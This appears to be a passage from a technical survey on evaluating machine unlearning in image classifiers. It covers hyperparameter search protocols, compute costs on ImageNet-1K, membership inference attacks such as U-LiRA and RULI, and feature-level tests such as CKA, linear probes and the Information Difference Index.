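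The two ImageNet studies' results also differ for SCRUB on Swin-T. After 100 random classes were removed, its retain accuracy was 28.0% in the older study and 68.3% in the newer one. This comparison is weaker because the base models differ. The retrained Swin-T scored 90.0% on the retain images in the older study and 79.3% in the newer one, and the listed training recipes have different learning rates. On test images of the retained classes, the retrained models were within 1.4 points of each other, while the SCRUB models were 39 points apart. A looser fit to the training images therefore can't explain the whole difference, but the older network may have been easier to damage.

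Random labelling failed in both studies on random classes, bird-like classes and Swin-T. One unlucky search is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, although neither group tuned for accuracy alone.

### Choosing what to optimise

Cadet et al. and Kim et al. tuned methods to come close to the retrained model, and Vahedifar et al. used that model in their selection rule. This is reasonable for research because it shows how close each method can get. A developer can't do the same for a real deletion request, because anyone who had the retrained model would deploy it. The published results are therefore closer to the best case than to what a developer should expect.

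In class removal, a developer knows most of the target results without retraining a model. Forget accuracy should be zero. Accuracy on held-out images of the retained classes should stay close to the original model's, because retraining hardly changes it. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, retraining changed it by 0.9 points for Kim and colleagues' random classes, 1.1 for Lee and colleagues', and 1.7 for the bird-like classes. Accuracy on the retain images is a worse guide, since retraining lowered it by 4 points in one study and raised it by 4 in the other. Instance removal is harder because the right forget accuracy isn't known in advance, though some scores can be computed without a retrained model.

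It may also be possible to estimate what the retrained model would predict. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) trains a small network, ResNet-8, on the retained images most similar to the forget set, and uses its predictions on the forget images in place of those from a retrained ResNet-56. For class removal, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) redistributes the probability that the original model gives to the removed class, then shifts the result towards classes similar to the removed one. Both papers use these estimates as training targets. The estimates could also help rank candidate settings with a fraction of the compute that retraining needs.

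An average can hide damage to particular classes. When Dolgova and Stich removed the digit 9 from MNIST, gradient ascent and random labelling reduced accuracy most on the digits that the network represents as similar to 9. They also analysed gradient ascent in linear regression, with a single deleted example $x_f$. To leading order, the extra squared error on a retained example $x_q$ is proportional to

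$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2,$$

so a retained example twice as strongly aligned with the deleted one suffers four times the damage. On ImageNet-1K, a setting that costs the ten most similar classes 50 points each lowers the average over 900 classes by less than 0.6 points. A search on average accuracy would hardly notice.

Dolgova and Stich also proved, for a simplified linear classifier, that random labelling with fresh labels at every step doesn't approach the retrained model when training runs to convergence. Researchers therefore need to tune the number of epochs rather than just set it high.

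### When the search uses the reported score

Kim and colleagues chose the number of epochs using H-LR, a score that combines AGL with a comparison of inner layers, and then reported it. Lee and colleagues selected settings by H-Mean, a similar combination of nine measures, and also ranked the methods by it. Both scores include accuracy on test images, so the test images influenced the choice of settings.

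Luck is a small part of the problem on ImageNet-1K, where the retained classes have 45,000 test images. The larger part is that the settings suit one score and one forget set. A method with many adjustable settings can be tuned to fit both, and its inventors have the strongest reason to do so.

Lee and colleagues' experiments with EC, the method they propose, indicate how much tuning can affect results. They tried seven combinations of EC's loss weights on the same 100 random classes that they use for the main comparison, and adopted the combination with the highest H-Mean. Scores ranged from 78.7 to 85.8, a difference of about 7 points. Even the lowest was higher than the 70.7 reached by contrastive unlearning, the best existing method.

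### A separate forget set for tuning

The remedy is to tune on one forget set and report results on another that shares no classes with it. A researcher searches for settings on the first set, using a retrained model as the target if needed, and applies them unchanged to the second. This also matches the position of a developer, who can run one search and one retraining before anybody asks for a deletion and then has to handle each request with the settings already chosen.

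Researchers in continual learning, where a network learns new tasks one after another, already work this way. In their continual-learning experiments, for example, Vahedifar and colleagues selected settings on half of the classes and applied them to the other half without further tuning, because a search that includes future tasks has an unfair advantage. The same concern applies to unlearning, where future deletion requests are just as unknown. In their unlearning experiments, they kept the test images out of the search but chose settings for their own method separately for each task and seed.

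Kim and colleagues ran something close to this test when they reused their settings from random classes on groups of similar classes. This was a more realistic trial than a fresh search would have been. Pseudo-labelling passed in every case. SCRUB's retain accuracy of 3.5% fairly represents what a developer would have got from those settings, although better ones evidently exist.

The second forget set has to be a different kind of set from the first, because a test on another 100 random classes would probably have missed SCRUB's problem. The two sets should also be about the same size, because a larger forget set means more updates per epoch, which changes the effect of each setting. Reusing settings tuned on another dataset is even riskier, as Triantafillou and colleagues found.

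### What a search costs on ImageNet-1K

Kim and colleagues measured how long each method takes to remove 100 random classes. These times determine how long 300 trials per method would take on one graphics card. The last column shows how many complete runs fit into the 4,667 minutes that retraining took.

| | One run, minutes | 300 trials, days | Runs in the time of one retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
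| Random labelling | 25 | 5 | 188 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 30 | 6 | 155 |
| SCRUB | 330 | 69 | 14 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 568 | 118 | 8 |
| DUCK | 914 | 190 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,201 | 250 | 3 |

Running 300 trials for each of the nine methods in that study would take 770 days. Scoring takes about 17 minutes more per model, or 3.5 days for 300 trials. This makes tuning random labelling take two thirds longer but hardly changes the time for DUCK.

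A search of this size can take more time than unlearning saves. Three hundred SCRUB trials take as long as 21 retrainings, so a developer who needed a new search for each request would do better to retrain. Each SCRUB run takes about 4,340 minutes less than retraining, so if the settings carry over from one request to the next, the time saved makes up for the search after 23 requests. DUCK would need about 73 requests, and pseudo-labelling only 2.

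### Equal trials or equal compute

If every method gets the same number of tuning trials, DUCK uses 37 times as much computation as random labelling. This approach suits a comparison of how well each method can perform when computation is no concern. Giving each method the same amount of computation lets faster methods try more settings, which suits a developer with a fixed budget. In the time one retraining takes, random labelling could try 188 settings and DUCK only 5.

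Five trials are few for tuning a method with a learning rate, a number of epochs, two loss weights and a temperature, though they may be enough if the results don't depend much on the exact settings. Kim and colleagues plotted H-LR against learning rate and number of epochs for pseudo-labelling and DUCK, the two methods that did best in their study, and found it stable around the settings they had chosen. A similar plot for SCRUB would have been more useful, since it could have shown how close the chosen settings were to ones that destroy the network.

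Each rule favors some methods over others, but a researcher can avoid choosing between them by plotting each method's best result so far against the computation spent on its search. The researcher could use this plot to answer both questions and to see whether a slow method was still improving when its budget ran out.

### Cheaper searches

The number of epochs is the easiest setting to tune with little compute. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* scored almost every method after each epoch and kept the network from the best epoch. Suppose a grid has five learning rates and run lengths of 5, 10, 15 and 20 epochs. Running each combination separately takes 250 epochs in total. Running each learning rate once for 20 epochs and scoring the network after every epoch takes 100, and also covers the run lengths in between.

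Using networks saved during one long run in place of separate shorter runs works less well when the learning rate falls on a schedule tied to the planned length, because a 20-epoch run stopped at epoch 5 then differs from a 5-epoch run. For SCRUB, only networks saved after a restoring epoch are comparable.

Using a sample of images makes frequent scoring practical. At an accuracy of 80%, a random sample of 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.4 points, which is small enough for rejecting bad settings. The sample is less than 1% of the images used to compute the full accuracies, so scoring would take seconds instead of 17 minutes.

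Some settings hardly need tuning. SSD has one setting for which weights to shrink and another for how strongly to shrink them. *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (2024) reports an Optuna search on removing the rocket class from CIFAR-100, in which the choice of weights mattered a great deal and the strength very little. Fixing the strength at 1 leaves one setting to search, so 10 trials can cover as many of its values as 100 trials on a two-dimensional grid. That result comes from one class and one network, so it would need checking on ImageNet-1K.

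### A protocol for class removal on ImageNet-1K

The steps below suit a comparison of methods that remove 100 classes. The searches for random labelling, pseudo-labelling, SCRUB and DUCK would take about 13 days on one graphics card, and retraining for the two reporting sets would take another 6 or 7 days. Running 300 trials for each of these four methods would take about 270 days.

1. **Draw three forget sets with no classes in common.** Two contain 100 random classes each, and the third contains 100 classes that resemble each other, such as the bird-like ones. Tune on one random set and report results on the other two. SCRUB's settings looked fine on random classes and failed on similar ones.

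2. **Split the test images in half.** Use one half during the search and the other for the final results, so that the reported accuracies played no part in the choice. Cadet and colleagues and Vahedifar and colleagues kept their test images separate in this way.

3. **Write down the selection rule before the first trial.** For example, discard every candidate with a forget accuracy above 2%, then take the one with the highest accuracy on held-out images of the retained classes. This rule needs no retrained model. It also avoids the trap in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, where most of the settings that preserved accuracy best had failed to unlearn. If no candidate passes, report the failure along with the best attempts.

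4. **Give every method the same computation.** The time of one retraining is a natural limit, because a search that costs more is hard to justify for a single request. State how many trials each method received.

5. **Search the learning rate first, over a wide range.** The values that Lee and colleagues selected differ by a factor of 200 between methods. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, extend the range. Score a sample of images after each epoch instead of starting a new run for each run length.

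6. **Test the settings on either side of the best one.** Halve and double the learning rate, and prefer a slightly worse candidate if its neighbours also work. The two SCRUB versions that agreed on random classes show why the best score alone isn't enough.

7. **Run the chosen settings unchanged on the reporting sets, with at least three new seeds.** Retrain once for each of these sets to provide the standard. Report accuracy on the retained classes most similar to the removed ones as well as the average, since Dolgova and Stich found the worst damage there. Publish the full grid and the selected values, including those for the authors' own method.

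## Removing individual images and testing with membership attacks

Requests to delete personal data usually concern a few photographs, not a whole class. Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, tested this kind of removal on an ImageNet-1K model. By their main score, SCRUB left the model practically unchanged, and random labelling did worse than no unlearning. They had no retrained model to compare with, so these results depend on how reliable their substitute score is. Membership inference attacks test more directly whether a removed photograph has left traces, but the strong ones require training many models.

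### Softening the answers on forget images

LoTUS starts from the fact that a network tends to be more confident about photographs it trained on than about new ones. Like SCRUB, it uses a teacher and a student that both start as copies of the original model, and the teacher stays fixed. On forget images, the student learns to match a softened version of the teacher's probabilities, in which the top class has a smaller lead. A temperature controls the softening:

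$$\tau=\exp\bigl(\alpha\,[a_U(S)-a_O(V)]\bigr).$$

Here $a_U(S)$ is the student's current accuracy on the forget set $S$, $a_O(V)$ is the original model's accuracy on a set $V$ of images outside its training data, and $\alpha$ is 2. Suppose the student labels 95% of the forget images correctly and the original model labels 75% of new images correctly. The temperature is then $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, which turns teacher probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 into about 0.85, 0.08 and 0.06. When the two accuracies are equal, the temperature is 1 and the softening stops. If forget accuracy drops below the original model's accuracy on new images, the temperature falls below 1 and the targets become sharper. Random labelling and SCRUB have no such correction.

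Softening alone doesn't change which class scores highest, so LoTUS also adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the teacher's scores. When this noise is added to log-probabilities, each class comes out on top with exactly the probability the teacher gave it. A forget image with a probability of 0.95 for apple would therefore get a different top class only one time in 20.

This may explain why LoTUS hardly lowers forget accuracy. After LoTUS removed 10% of Tiny ImageNet from a ResNet-18, the model still labelled 91% of the forget images correctly, compared with 58% for the retrained model. With a vision transformer (ViT), the figures were 96% and 90%. Spartalis and colleagues argue that the high accuracy shows the model has stayed useful, because LoTUS came closest of all the methods to the retrained model's full set of output probabilities. That defence is fair for the ViT but much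 weaker for the ResNet-18, where the 33-point gap means the network still contains a lot of information about the removed images.

### Five thousand ImageNet photographs

For the ImageNet-1K experiment, Spartalis and colleagues used a ViT and assumed that the developer could no longer reach most of the training data. The forget set had 5,000 photographs, about 0.4% of the training images, or five per class. Only 45,000 retain images were available. The baselines ran with settings from their original papers, and each experiment used three random seeds. In this table, a lower divergence is meant to be better:

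| | Retrain-free divergence (× 10,000) | Retain accuracy (%) | Attack score (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.22 | 94 | 71 | |
| LoTUS | 1.11 | 94 | 61 | 10.7 |
| SSD | 1.23 | 94 | 71 | 22.6 |
| SCRUB | 1.24 | 94 | 71 | 24.5 |
| Random labelling | 1.80 | 95 | 74 | 19.4 |
| SalUn | 1.83 | 95 | 74 | 59.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.17 | 97 | 80 | 18.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.22 | 97 | 78 | 16.2 |
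| UNSIR | 2.54 | 99 | 77 | 33.1 |
| Bad Teacher | 3.16 | 77 | 52 | 11.7 |

SCRUB and SSD matched the original model on all three measures, so they probably barely changed it. Five other methods raised the divergence, the attack score and retain accuracy. Retain accuracy most likely rose because the network memorised the 45,000 retain images it was repeatedly trained on. It is measured only on those images, so it can't show whether the network became worse on the other 1.2 million. Bad Teacher's divergence varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 3.25) that its average means little.

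Only LoTUS improved on the original model, by 9% in divergence and 10 points in attack score. The 10-point drop may be too large, which would mean that LoTUS made the network more uncertain about the forget images than retraining does. On Tiny ImageNet, where Spartalis and colleagues did retrain the ViT, the retrained model had an attack score of 76%, and SCRUB and SSD were only 3 points above it. On CIFAR-10 the retrained model scored 88%. The ideal score on both datasets was therefore well above 50%, and nobody knows what it is on ImageNet-1K.

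In the same experiment, random labelling didn't collapse retain accuracy when Spartalis and colleagues mixed nine correctly labelled photographs with every relabelled one. This is only limited evidence about random labelling with retain images at this scale, because their forget set was about a twenty-fifth the size of one with 100 whole classes. Retain images also don't guarantee stability. On Tiny ImageNet, random labelling had an average retain accuracy of 64% with a standard deviation of 55 points, which is what two normal runs at 96% and one at zero would produce.

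### A divergence score without retraining

The usual version of the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities predicted by the unlearned model and those predicted by a retrained one, averaged over the images in the forget set. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same.

The retrain-free version replaces the retrained model with the original model's behaviour on new images. For each class $c$, let $P_c$ be the unlearned model's average probabilities on forget images of that class, and $Q_c$ the original model's average probabilities on unseen images of that class. With $K$ classes, the score is

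$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\mathrm{JS}(P_c\,\|\,Q_c).$$

The idea is sound, since a retrained model should treat forget images much as the original model treats new ones. Spartalis and colleagues checked it by calculating both versions for the same unlearned models, across ten combinations of network, dataset and forget-set size, and found an average correlation of 0.92. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MUFAC, a set of face photographs. The correlation was lowest, at 0.84, for the ViT with 10% of CIFAR-100 removed. This combination is probably the closest of the ten to the ImageNet experiment, because it has the same type of network and the most classes. The check did not include Tiny ImageNet, although they had retrained models for it.

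A high correlation on small datasets doesn't guarantee that the score works on ImageNet-1K, where it averages over far fewer images per class. Removing 10% of the training set leaves 500 forget images per class in CIFAR-10 and 50 in CIFAR-100, while the ImageNet experiment had only five. Even a perfectly retrained model would score above zero there, because $P_c$ and $Q_c$ are computed from different small sets of images. Without knowing that model's score, we can't tell whether LoTUS's improvement from 1.22 to 1.11 closes most of the gap to it or very little.

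Averaging by class can also hide errors on individual images. If the unlearned model is too confident about one apple and equally underconfident about another, the class average may be exactly right. Each correlation is calculated from only nine methods, so a few very poor ones can make it high even if the score ranks the good ones badly. The comparison also favours LoTUS, because its temperature already steers the student towards the original model's accuracy on unseen images.

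The published values are also too small for the formula as written. If the original model confidently mislabels one of a class's five unseen photographs, while the unlearned model gets all five forget images right, that class alone has a divergence of about 0.075. Two such classes in a thousand would push the score above the original model's 0.000122. The code probably divides by the number of classes a second time. This wouldn't change the ranking of the methods on ImageNet-1K, but it would make scores on different datasets hard to compare.

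Retraining one model would have resolved much of this uncertainty, and Kim and colleagues' retraining shows that this is feasible for anyone with the full training set.

### One threshold for every image

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) divides membership attacks into population-level attacks, which judge all images by the same rule, and example-level attacks, which use a separate rule for each image.

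Cadet and colleagues used an attack of the first kind for most of their benchmark. They computed the unlearned model's loss on each forget image and on an equal number of images from outside the training set. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to separate the two groups. Since the loss was its only input, this amounts to finding the best loss threshold. They repeated this ten times, each time holding out a tenth of the images to test the classifier.

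On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the attack was right 73% of the time against the original model and 49% against the retrained one. It was right 51% of the time against SCRUB, 50% against fine-tuning and 49% against random labelling. By this test, all three methods hid the removed images as well as retraining did.

But a single threshold does not reliably separate easy images from memorised ones. Cadet and colleagues ran the attack on ten retrained models, none of which had seen the forget images, and it classified 10% of those images as training images all ten times. If the errors were independent, with a 50% chance each time, this would happen to one image in 1,024. These are presumably clear, typical photographs on which any well-trained network has a low loss. The reverse error matters more for privacy. An unusual photograph can have a high loss even after the network has partly memorised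 it, so the attack classifies it as unseen.

### A separate test for each image

U-LiRA, the unlearning likelihood-ratio attack, avoids this confusion by comparing each photograph only with itself. The attacker trains many models of the same type, called shadow models. Some train on the photograph and then unlearn it, and others never train on it. If $p$ is a model's probability for the photograph's true label, the attacker records $s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for every shadow model and estimates how $s$ is distributed in each group. For the model under attack, the test is the ratio

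$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{\Pr(s\mid x\text{ in training, then unlearned})}{\Pr(s\mid x\text{ never in training})}.$$

Suppose that models which never saw an odd photograph of an apple typically give it a probability of 0.3, and models that unlearned it typically give it 0.6. If $s$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, a model that gives it 0.55 is about eight times as likely to have unlearned the photograph as never to have seen it. A single threshold of 0.8 for all images would have missed this photograph and flagged an easy photograph of an apple to which every model gives 0.98.

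Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, found U-LiRA far more accurate than a simpler attack against every unlearning method they tried. However, the methods ranked similarly under both attacks. A simple attack may therefore be good enough to show which of two methods leaks less, even though it badly underestimates how much they leak.

Cadet and colleagues tested the best methods in their benchmark with the U-LiRA membership attack, using ResNet models on CIFAR-10. Masked-Small-Gradients and Convolution-Transpose resisted the attack. Both make large changes to the convolutional layers before repairing the network, which may destroy traces of individual images that gentler methods leave behind.

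### What 640 models would cost on ImageNet-1K

For their U-LiRA test, Cadet and colleagues trained only 64 models from scratch. They unlearned ten different forget sets from each, which produced 640 unlearned models per method. Tuning took another 6,400 trials per method.

Kim and colleagues' running times, 4,667 minutes for retraining a ResNet-50 and 330 for removing 100 classes with SCRUB, give a rough idea of the cost on ImageNet-1K:

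| Step | Runs | Days on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 64 | 207 |
| Unlearning with SCRUB | 640 | 147 |
| Tuning SCRUB | 6,400 | 1,467 |

The total is about five years on one card, or roughly 131,000 dollars at an assumed 3 dollars an hour. Tuning accounts for four fifths of it. With settings from a smaller search, the test would take just under a year and cost about 25,000 dollars. Further methods could reuse the 64 trained models. The training runs are independent, so 64 cards could finish them in a little over three days. This much computing is a lot for a university group but little for a company that trains large models.

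### Attacking the images that networks memorise

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that even U-LiRA has underestimated leakage, mainly because researchers tested it on randomly chosen images. Most images leave little trace in a network, and averaging over them hides the few that leave a strong one. Using 256 shadow models, they identified 627 highly memorised images among 25,000 from CIFAR-10 (2.5%). On CIFAR-100, the share was about 10%.

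Their attack, RULI, also changes which models are compared. U-LiRA compares models that unlearned an image with retrained models. But unlearning other images shifts a network's confidence on everything, so a difference between the two groups may not come from the image in question. RULI instead compares models that unlearned the image with models that never trained on it but unlearned other images. It keeps the comparison with retrained models as a separate test of how closely unlearning imitates retraining.

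They measured how many removed images the attacker finds when the rule is so strict that it wrongly flags only 1% of the images that were never in the training set. Guessing would find 1%. These are the results for SCRUB on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs:

| Attack | Images attacked | Attack accuracy (%) | Removed images found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random images of one class | 53.8 | 1.1 |
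| RULI | Random images of one class | 53.3 | 1.7 |
| U-LiRA | Memorised images | 62.8 | 8.6 |
| RULI | Memorised images | 65.5 | 11.8 |

When tested on memorised images, RULI found ten times as many removed images as U-LiRA did in its usual setting. Most of that increase comes from the choice of images, since U-LiRA reaches 8.6% on the same images. The new comparison adds about 3 percentage points. The U-LiRA figures come from Naderloui and colleagues' implementation, which may differ from the original.

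SCRUB had more trouble removing the memorised images when the forget set also contained ordinary ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging updates over a batch makes them too weak to remove the images that left the strongest traces. When they sorted the forget images by how strongly the network had memorised them and unlearned similar ones together, the share the attack found fell to 3%. Sorting requires an estimate of memorisation for every image, which takes a lot of computation. Even when only 5% of the forget set was highly memorised, the attack still found 8.7% of those images.

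On Tiny ImageNet, Naderloui and colleagues used Swin-small, a vision transformer, and compared RULI with a population-level attack, not with U-LiRA. SCRUB's results were:

| Images attacked | Population-level attack, found (%) | RULI, found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Memorised images only | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| Memorised images mixed with others | 1.0 | 10.9 |

The population-level attack did hardly better than guessing. RULI found six times as many random images and about eleven times as many memorised ones in the mixed set. Each percentage is based on 250 removed images, so 10.9% means about 27 images, and the exact ratios are uncertain. The network had also been pretrained, most likely on ImageNet photographs, the source of Tiny ImageNet's pictures. It was then fine-tuned for only two epochs, so the experiment measures traces of that brief fine-tuning and is weaker evidence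 about models trained from scratch.

A method that resists the attack well does not necessarily imitate retraining well. When a method pruned small weights and then fine-tuned the network, the attack found only 1.4% of the memorised images on CIFAR-10. But in the separate comparison with retrained models, this method was easier to detect than SCRUB, at 23.3% against 8.8%. A developer who mainly wants to protect people's privacy might still prefer it.

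The attacks also revealed damage that average accuracy did not show. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB's retain accuracy was 97.6%, 2 points below the retrained model's. But its accuracy on the highly memorised images that should have stayed in the model was 70.1%, compared with 96.2% for the retrained model. Unlearning some unusual photographs had evidently made the network forget other unusual ones.

Tiny ImageNet was the largest image dataset in these experiments. Training RULI's 90 shadow models on ImageNet-1K would take 292 days at Kim and colleagues' speed, and training the 256 models for finding memorised images would take another 830 days. An ImageNet model overfits less than a CIFAR-10 model, so it may memorise a smaller share of its training images. Even 1% of the training set, though, would be about 13,000 images.

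### Confidence attacks after class removal

Membership attacks are much less informative when the forget set consists of whole classes. Kim and colleagues used a common version based on the model's confidence. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to separate retain images from test images, then applied it to the forget images. The score is the share of forget images that the classifier labels as unseen. *Forget Vectors at Play* (2024) defines it the same way.

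After the removal of 100 random ImageNet-1K classes, gradient ascent scored 98 out of 100 on the membership attack and SCRUB scored 99, even though gradient ascent had ruined the model and SCRUB had left it usable. The scores don't reflect that difference because they are based only on forget images. Once a network stops recognising the removed classes, it assigns low confidence to their old labels, and the attack classifies their images as unseen whether or not the rest of the network works. For class removal, the attack therefore adds little to what forget accuracy already shows.

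Stronger attacks of the same kind don't solve the problem, because the removed class's images still differ in content from the comparison images. Naderloui and colleagues therefore left class removal out of their experiments.

After a class is removed, an unlearned model may give it zero probability, as a retrained model would, but distribute the rest differently among the remaining classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny proposes an attack that detects this difference from the probabilities of the classes nearest to the removed one. It exposed every existing method tested. Random labelling should be especially easy to detect this way, since it ignores which classes are similar. Training towards an estimate of the retrained model's probabilities reduced this difference. On CIFAR-10, it brought the new attack's result 46% closer to that of retrained models than the best earlier method did, and U-LiRA's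 result 19% closer.

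## What the inner layers still hold

A classifier's encoder is all the layers before the last one, which together produce the feature vector. Accuracies and most membership attacks use only the network's outputs, so a method can do well on them by changing only the last layer. Jeon and colleagues deliberately did this by freezing the encoder of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and training only the last layer to copy the original model's outputs with the removed class masked out. After 6.2 seconds, forget accuracy was zero, and the model came closer to the retrained one on a membership attack than five published methods did, even though its encoder was unchanged.

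*An Illusion of Unlearning?* restricted published methods to the last layer in the same way. When SCRUB removed ten CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy on their test images fell to 0.3% when all layers were trained and to zero when only the last layer was. Accuracy on the other classes was 74.6% and 74.0%, respectively, so the two versions are practically the same in accuracy.

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) raised this concern before these studies did. It applied exact unlearning to only the final layers of ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers. Its test still detected the deleted information when unlearning covered almost 30% of the layers. When unlearning covered half the layers, it was unclear whether the information was gone or the test was too weak to find it.

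### Comparing features with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks represent the same images. Put one network's feature vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other's in the rows of $Y$, then subtract each column's mean. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply it by 100. If each network had a single feature, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two, so a correlation of 0.9 would give 81. Rotating or rescaling a network's features doesn't change the score, which is useful because two networks can make the same distinctions with different neurons.

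Kim and colleagues compared the features of each of their unlearned ImageNet-1K models with those of the original and retrained models. After 100 random classes were removed, all nine methods produced models whose features were closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's, both on ImageNet images and on the study's three other datasets (Office-Home, CUB and DomainNet-126). The table gives the average CKA with the retrained model over those three datasets.

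| | CKA with the retrained model |
|---|---|
| Original model | 84.6 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 86.9 |
| DUCK | 86.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.2 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 79.2 |
| SCAR | 66.1 |
| SCRUB | 61.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 9.4 |
| SalUn | 8.7 |
| Random labelling | 5.6 |

Pseudo-labelling and DUCK moved the features about two points towards the retrained model. Every other method moved them further away, and the last three destroyed them. Being closer to the original can therefore mean that a method changed the features very little or changed them a great deal in the wrong direction.

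The comparison is also biased against unlearning, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights while the retrained model starts from new random ones. Even two networks trained on identical images would not reach a CKA of 100 if their starting weights differed. Without knowing what they would reach, it is hard to say how much of the remaining difference is related to the forget set. A fairer test is whether the unlearned model's features are closer to the retrained model's than the original's were. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK narrowly pass this test.

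Removing random classes hardly changes what a network learns, so there was little room to improve. Kim and colleagues measured a CKA similarity of 88 between the original and retrained models on ImageNet images, and Lee and colleagues measured 86.2 on test images of the removed classes. Kim and colleagues attribute the high similarity to classes in the retain set that resemble the removed ones.

The results on bird photographs support this. The CKA between the original and retrained models was 82.1 when the removed classes were random, 69.7 when they were the 100 most bird-like, and 59.6 when they were the 300 most bird-like. Different starting weights affect all three comparisons, so most of the drop must come from the missing classes. With the 100 most bird-like classes removed, pseudo-labelling raised the CKA with the retrained model to 75.0 and DUCK raised it to 78.2, but most of the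 gap remained.

### Training a new last layer

A linear probe tests whether the features still separate the removed classes:

1. Freeze the encoder of the unlearned model.
2. Replace the last layer with a new one.
3. Train the new layer on all the training images, including the forget set, with their true labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on test images of the removed classes.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (April 2026) ran this test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet. The figures are percent accuracy on test images of the removed classes, averaged over several choices of class. The number before each arrow is the unlearned model's own accuracy, and the number after it is the probe's.

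| Classes removed | Original, probe | Retrained, probe | SCRUB | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 → 74.8 | 0.0 → 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 94.0 | 67.3 | 0.0 → 78.2 | 0.0 → 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 0.2 → 72.4 | 0.0 → 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 75.9 | 60.9 | 0.3 → 66.9 | 0.0 → 72.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 1.2 → 56.0 | 0.4 → 58.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 5.5 → 56.9 | 1.0 → 57.8 |

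SCRUB's accuracy rose from about zero to more than 70% in three of the six settings. On the single CIFAR-10 class, however, the probe scored slightly higher on the retrained model, at 77.4%, even though that model's encoder never saw the removed class. Features learned from cats, deer and horses are evidently good enough to separate dogs once the probe is trained on labelled dog images. A high probe accuracy is therefore evidence of incomplete unlearning only if it exceeds the retrained model's.

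SCRUB leaves no excess when one CIFAR class is removed, but it leaves 11 points for three CIFAR-10 classes, 6 for ten CIFAR-100 classes and 27 for twenty Tiny ImageNet classes. On Tiny ImageNet, its encoder kept about three quarters of the difference between the original and the retrained model. Random labelling kept slightly more there, and also left a clear excess on CIFAR-10, where SCRUB did much better. Shared features can therefore explain the most quoted single-class numbers, but not the results for larger removals.

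The CIFAR-100 result for one class should be interpreted cautiously, because the retrained model's probe scored 10 points higher than the original's. Each class has only 100 test images, and SCRUB's probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 points across the five classes tried. The probe may also be biased toward predicting the new class. A retrained encoder has already packed its retained training images into tight clusters, so most of the probe's remaining errors, and therefore most of its training, involve the new class.

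*An Illusion of Unlearning?* also explains how a model can have zero forget accuracy and well-separated features at once. When a classifier fits its training data almost perfectly, the features of each class gather around a mean $\mu_k$, and the last layer's weight vector for that class, $w_k$, points in the same direction. This pattern is known as neural collapse. Suppose it holds and the features stay fixed during unlearning. The paper proves that pushing up the loss on class $k$, while training normally on the others, leads to

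$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

The weight vector for the removed class turns to point directly away from that class's features. The class then gets a negative score on its own images and the model never predicts it for them, although those images still form a cluster that a new layer can detect.

The proof applies better to small datasets than to ImageNet-1K, where Lee and colleagues' original ResNet-50 was far from the nearly perfect fit that neural collapse requires. The paper also reports no probes on datasets larger than Tiny ImageNet, so it doesn't show what a new last layer would recover after 100 ImageNet-1K classes are removed.

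The proposed remedy is to fix each class's last-layer weights to the mean of that class's features and recompute them after every epoch, so that unlearning has to change the encoder. The paper reports lower probe accuracies than the retrained model's and counts this as an improvement. Only UNSIR achieved this in all six settings, and the resulting models still labelled 9% to 21% of the test images from the removed classes correctly without a probe. If the goal is to match the retrained model, these models fail on both measures.

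### The Information Difference Index

The index of Jeon and colleagues builds the retrained model into the measurement. Let $I_\ell$ be the mutual information between the features at layer $\ell$ and a label that marks each image as belonging to the forget set or not. Mutual information measures how much the features reveal about that label. With superscripts $u$, $r$ and $o$ for the unlearned, retrained and original models,

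$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell\bigl(I_\ell^{u}-I_\ell^{r}\bigr)}{\sum_\ell\bigl(I_\ell^{o}-I_\ell^{r}\bigr)}.$$

The index is 0 for the retrained model and 1 for the original. If the layers' information adds up to 1.2 for the original, 0.8 for the retrained model and 1.0 for the unlearned one, the index is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A negative value means that the unlearned model's features contain less information about the forget set than the retrained model's do.

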